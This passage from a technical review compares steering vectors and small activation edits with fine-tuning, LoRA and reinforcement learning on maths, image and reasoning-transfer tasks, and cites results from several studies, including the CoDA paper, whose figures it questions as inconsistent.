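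Better evidence comes from how the models performed before any training. Qwen2.5-7B already reached 73.4% on the 500 MATH problems when it answered each one several times and took a majority vote, so the vectors mainly taught it to give on its first attempt an answer it could already find. In the image experiments, Meral and colleagues selected prompts that SD3.5-M had failed with three random starts. With a fourth, it succeeded on 14.9% of them, so the ability was present but unreliable. On those prompts, the vectors recovered 97.7% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

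The benefit also depends on the model. In *Model Whisper*, Kang, Shi and Chen (2025) used unlabelled test questions to train vectors that go in front of the input. Average accuracy on maths tests rose by 17.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only 0.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Updating all the weights by a similar method raised accuracy by 14.1 and 0.2 points respectively. Since the larger update barely helped Llama either, the small size of the vectors was probably not what limited its gain.

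The distinction is a matter of degree, though. FLUX.1-dev could already draw faces, hair and clothes, and a fixed vector can select a new combination of them. This may be why the vectors recovered about three quarters of the similarity even for people who do not exist. The resulting portraits had the right general appearance but often looked like someone else.

The training method could also explain why a small edit falls short, because the experiments on new people changed both the method and the task. Morris and colleagues kept the task fixed and compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 76% and reached 91% with reinforcement learning and 83% with supervised training when each method could change only 13 numbers. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%. Their explanation is that a reward indicates only whether the model's answer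 was right, while supervised training also makes the model imitate every detail of the example solutions, which takes more capacity. A small edit could therefore fall short after supervised training even when the model already has the ability the task requires.

A fixed vector can sometimes come close to full fine-tuning. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained one vector per layer on six tasks for each of four language models. The vectors averaged about 1.5 to 5 points below full fine-tuning. The largest gap for Qwen 3 4B was on ListOps, a test of nested operations on long lists, where the vectors scored 65.3%, full fine-tuning 77.1% and LoRA 78.0%. The ListOps gap was under 4 points on the other three models, so the task alone does not explain Qwen's larger gap.

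It would be hard to separate the two explanations completely. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, so it can hardly teach an ability that the model never shows. It therefore works mostly when the model already has some of the ability.

For a classifier in a new domain, training a new linear head on some labelled target representations and testing it on others shows whether the frozen model still computes what the task requires. If the new head separates the classes well, a small correction may be enough. If it doesn't, adding a constant just before the head won't help, and the model needs an earlier edit or new weights. More data can also favor updating weights. Fine-tuning overtook steering for the accents with about 800 training pairs, and updating normalization weights did better than FOA on corrupted images.

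### When fine-tuning has only source data

Fine-tuning has a clear advantage only if its data resemble the target. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, studied transfer between reasoning tasks when only the source task has worked solutions. CoDA freezes the language model and trains a small network A that edits the representation h at one layer:

z = h + A(h)

Because A depends on h, this is not a fixed vector. It is trained to make z for each source question match the representation that the model computes when it sees the question with its worked solution, and to make the distributions of z match between source and target questions. The second aim uses target questions but no answers.

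Averaged over eight models and eight transfers, CoDA reports 73.8% accuracy, compared with 67.6% for the unedited models. Using the mean difference between source representations with and without worked solutions as a fixed vector gave 70.3%, and training the fixed vector gave 71.3%. LoRA trained on the source task lowered accuracy to 61.7%. This suggests that even a simple average can beat fine-tuning when the fine-tuning data come from outside the target domain.

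The figures are weak evidence because some are inconsistent and others are improbably uniform. The text gives 27.7% for the trained vector on Gemma 3 27B, while the table gives 81.9%. On two of the Qwen models, the trained vector beats the mean difference by exactly 1.1 points in all eight transfers, which would be very unlikely if the tests were run separately.
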